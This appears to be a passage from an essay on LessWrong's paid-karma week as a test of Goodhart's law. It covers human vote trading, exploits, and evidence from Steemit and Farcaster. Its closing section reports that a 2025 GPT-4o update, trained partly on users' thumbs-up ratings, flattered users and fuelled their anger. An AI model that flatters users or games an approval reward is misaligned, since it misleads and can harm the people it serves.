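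By then TLW had stayed away for the rest of the week and considered deleting the account. TLW decided to keep it, but to avoid controversial opinions and assume that anything posted on LessWrong might later be used against its author. GreaterWrong lists a question from TLW dated 9 April, two days after the payments stopped, asking whether the settings for hidden comments were broken.

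## Is the week a good demonstration of Goodhart's law?

Users found ways to cheat within hours of the announcement, but that alone doesn't make Good Heart Week a textbook case of Goodhart's law. The law is about a measure losing its connection with what it stood for, and a few people can cheat without that happening. LessWrong's reference page on the law, *Goodhart's Law*, does list the announcement among its posts.

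### A throwaway line

Charles Goodhart's law was originally about central banks. In the early 1970s they began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, choosing measures that had moved in step with incomes and therefore with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that banks had targeted. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

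This history comes from a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The account calls the remark humorous and says it rested on limited observation, so the law, like the tokens, began largely as a joke. Goodhart also said in an interview, Radix UK's *Big data*, that a throwaway line in a speech had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of serious articles had.

On LessWrong, posts with more karma tended to be better. Showing that this regularity collapsed during the paid week would require a judgement of each post's value that didn't depend on the paid votes. The Annual Review comes closest, but five reviewed posts from the paid week and five from the next are too few to show whether karma had become a worse guide to quality. The case for the week as a demonstration of Goodhart's law therefore rests mostly on how people behaved.

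### Four ways for a measure to fail

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety theorist, identified four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail under the names regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional** Goodhart occurs because selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a post's score is its value (10, 20 or 30 points) plus luck (−10, 0 or 10 points), with all nine combinations equally likely.

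| Score | Ways to get it (value + luck) | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 + 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 + 0, 20 + 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 30 − 10, 20 + 0, 10 + 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 − 10, 10 + 0 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 − 10 | 10 |

The post with 40 points is still the best, but it is worth only 30. If a point of value is worth a dollar, a site that pays a dollar per point of score overpays for this post by $10 and underpays for the unlucky post at the bottom by $10. Over all nine combinations, the errors cancel out. Someone who knows the odds can also correct for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind of failure seems the easiest to beat.

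LessWrong's leaderboard ranked writers by score, so it presumably favoured lucky ones, and Worley thought luck had helped him. But any ranking by karma favours lucky writers, whether or not the site is paying for karma that week.

**Extremal.** A measure can work well over the range where people have observed it and fail beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The announcement joked about this mistake by suggesting that paying ten or a hundred times as much per token might bring "linear returns in quality content". LessWrong never tried it. The number of posts roughly doubled, the typical score hardly moved, and the cap limited what anyone could gain by going further. Nothing that week was a clear case of extremal failure.

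In the **causal** form, people who rely on a measure weaken it by intervening, as when building a lot of windmills slows the wind. Karma had tracked quality because readers voted for what they liked. Lightcone gave them another reason to vote when it attached money to the result. The change in voters' motives that TLW described is the closest match.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, other people pursuing their own goals can also make a measure unreliable. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story that may be untrue. In it, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them.

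In their model, the reward adds the measure to whatever a person already wanted:

*new goal = old goal + measure*

During the week, LessWrong authors had their usual reasons for writing but also wanted karma for the money. An author with that added motive looks for a factor that raises karma and that the organisers ignored or assumed was fixed. For the vote traders, that factor was each other's votes. In a milder example, a user timed a post for Sunday's list, which could bring in more votes without improving the writing.

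This is the best match between the theory and the week. The tokens gave more people a reason to manipulate votes, but a member of the LessWrong team said the site already had a long history of it, from when karma couldn't be exchanged for anything.

The cobra story also ends worse than the week did, since the reward left India with more cobras than before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare.

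The user aphyer apparently earned $557 from hidden drafts, a very large gap between the measure and what it was meant to reward. Because LessWrong paid by the token, the scheme could have cost it at most that amount. If LessWrong had instead offered a single prize for first place, the scheme would have won the whole prize.

### What a voter is deciding

LessWrong users normally vote on whether a comment should be more visible. TLW argued that with a dollar attached, they vote instead on whether "the person who made this comment" should get more money, even if nobody is cheating.

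Readers can judge a comment and its author differently. A reader might find a comment insightful but withhold an upvote because they think its author does the site more harm than good. The same reader might upvote a poor comment by someone whose work they admire. In both cases the score becomes a worse guide for the next reader, even though the voter is sincere and breaks no rule.

A few voters had the author's income in mind. One user wrote that they had strong-downvoted the announcement "to deprive Ben Pace of money", then upvoted it after more thought. Another felt that a downvote took money from its target, and supporters of the donation lottery upvoted a post for the sake of charity. Some of this was joking. Votes are anonymous and come without reasons, so we can't tell how common such voting was.

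It is also debatable how much purer the votes were before the week. The FAQ asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, and paying a good writer is one way to get more good writing. TLW conceded that people could argue about the exact definition.

Another commenter complained that users had always upvoted comments they agreed with, and proposed separate votes: hearts for good comments, worth a dollar each, and likes for agreement, worth nothing. The aim was to keep LessWrong from funding political factions. This might have kept agreement out of the paid score, but users could still have given hearts to their friends.

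### Karma was a rough measure already

Jackson Wagner, who thought direct payment for new karma was "probably insane", warned that karma would be an imprecise measure of value even if nobody paid for it. He reproduced Nuño Sempere's list of 11 reasons, which was written about upvotes on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the list, introductory material gets more votes than advanced material, and well-known authors get more than unknown ones. Posts also do better if they are beautifully written, widely shared, or invite everyone to argue over minor details. Votes also depend on when a post is published and whether other strong posts appear at the same time.

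Many of these reasons should apply to LessWrong too. When Worley avoided specialised topics and benefited from his reputation, he was relying on biases that existed before the tokens. Payment gave him a reason to use them more. Money therefore shouldn't be blamed for every popular but slight post from the week.

Sempere also thought that value rises faster than votes, so a project whose post gets 100 upvotes is probably worth more than five whose posts get 20 each. A LessWrong commenter similarly judged that a 200-karma post was more than twice as hard to write and more than twice as valuable as a 100-karma post. If they are right, a flat rate of a dollar a point underpays the best work even when karma ranks every post correctly, which is a pricing mistake rather than an example of Goodhart's law.

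Wagner proposed several weaker uses of karma. One was to let users vote with it on community decisions, such as whether the forum should allow posts on a disputed subject. He feared that one vote per point would give a small core of members too much influence, and suggested using the weight of each user's strong vote instead. On LessWrong's scale, someone with 10,000 karma would then have three times the voting power of someone with 100, rather than a hundred times.

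Another proposal used impact certificates, which people would sell to fund charitable projects. A large funder would promise to buy the certificates a few years later, at prices reflecting how much good each project had done, and speculators would trade them in the meantime. To start the market, forum users would receive free credit based on their reputation, and could spend it only on certificates. They could keep the certificates as a form of donation, sell them immediately for a low price, or wait for a higher one.

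Wagner expected the credit to encourage much less bad writing than the tokens did, because it would reward past contributions, and writers could only hope that someone would make a similar offer again. That makes sense, since most of the karma counted would date from a time when nobody was writing for money. The credit would work less well a second time, because people would have learned to expect it.

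### Was a week long enough?

One commenter thought the joke was slightly off, because society already pays for popular content and Goodhart's law does not say that "monetizing an economy instantly crashes it". They did object that, with enough users, somebody would eventually break the system. They also argued that good ideas take a lot of preparation and that a small group of people tends to produce much of the best work, so it would be more efficient to put a few motivated writers on a salary instead of paying for karma.

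A week of decent posts is weak evidence against Goodhart's law. Goodhart said that regularities "tend to" collapse, and his own examples took several years to do so.

Another commenter said the experiment could never prove anything except that payment doesn't work. The commenter thought the scheme was too easy to game, and that any early success would apply only to people already on the site, because payment would eventually attract others who were willing to game it. This is a fair warning about reading too much into a good week, but the trial could have surprised people in other ways. If nobody had traded votes or written anything extra, there would have been reason to doubt that a dollar a point was enough to change behaviour.

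Some participants were more hopeful. One said the idea worked, at least for a single April Fools' Day, and cited lsusr, who was then leading the table with what the commenter considered good posts. Others were encouraged that users had downvoted the exploiters. But users could not downvote the hidden drafts, and they cannot easily punish someone for upvoting a friend's mediocre post, because they cannot see who upvoted it.

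### Paying for votes for years

Pace thought that over months or years, payment would select for people with different motives for being on the site and, importantly, for "different people who are doing the voting". After that, he wrote, "the game would be up". The week was too short to test this forecast.

Steemit, a social media site that pays users in its own cryptocurrency, offers a longer trial. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) studied its records from March 2016 to August 2018, covering 1.12 million users. Steemit divided a daily pool of money among posts according to the votes each received in its first seven days. Authors got at least 75% of a post's reward, and its voters shared the rest. Votes from users with more shares in Steemit counted for more, and anyone could buy shares.

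Li and Palanisamy looked for payments whose message contained only a link to the sender's own recent post. If the recipient voted for that post within seven days, they counted the payment as a suspected vote purchase. They found 2.9 million of these among 18.2 million transfers, or about 16%. The busiest seller made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million, a little under $9 per trade. At LessWrong's rate, a strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma was worth $9. Many of the sellers appeared to be bots, with words such as "boost", "promote" and "upvote" in their names.

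The bots rented voting power from large shareholders so that the votes they sold would carry more weight. One shareholder earned more than $1.5 million this way. This is close to what Pace predicted, because people who wanted income from votes had gained a lot of influence over which posts did well.

Payment also affected when people voted on Steemit. Voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared, when hardly anyone could have read it, and again just after 30 minutes, when a penalty for voting early ran out. Unlike LessWrong's voters, Steemit's had a direct financial reason to time their votes.

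Unlike Steemit users, LessWrong users also could not buy voting weight. LessWrong's moderators could remove posts and fine cheats, whereas no single authority on Steemit could delete bad posts. Steemit's growth followed the price of cryptocurrency, which suggests that it attracted investors from the start. Because payment was part of Steemit's design, there is no unpaid version to compare it with. The study makes Pace's forecast more plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly an established forum with active moderators would change.

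Steemit encouraged its users to fight cheats with downvotes more than two years before LessWrong's users did so. On 27 August 2019 it gave every user extra downvotes to use against vote manipulation. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, compared activity before and after the change. Bots cast fewer upvotes and received less money afterwards. But human users also upvoted less, posts and comments fell in total, and more people downvoted each other in apparent retaliation. Downvotes can therefore help a community defend its measure, but they may also harm honest users. Some LessWrong users had raised this concern, saying they were reluctant to comment in front of voters looking for cheats.

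Farcaster, a newer network that resembles Twitter, has also had trouble with quality. It allows anyone to set up a scheme that rewards users with tokens. In *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared users who received rewards with similar users who did not. Several kinds of reward led recipients to post more, but only two of the eight kinds brought them more likes. Tips from other users had no clear effect on how often people re-posted the recipients' writing, and rewards allocated by a formula reduced it.

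Yang and colleagues' result is less encouraging than LessWrong's week, when the typical score held up as the number of posts doubled. But their study measured quality by likes and re-posts, so it has the same weakness as judging LessWrong's posts by karma.

### Karma in advance

The announcement joked about using machine learning to predict karma and paying people before anyone had read their work. This resembles a real method of training chatbots, in which developers collect people's ratings of answers and train the model to produce answers that would rate highly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had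 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but good ratings from users persuaded the company to launch it. Users' approval was a poor guide to what the model should do even without a voting ring, and although they presumably liked the answers they approved of, much as LessWrong's readers liked Worley's posts about his job. The comparison is limited because a writer on LessWrong could ignore the money, whereas training changes the model itself to earn more reward.
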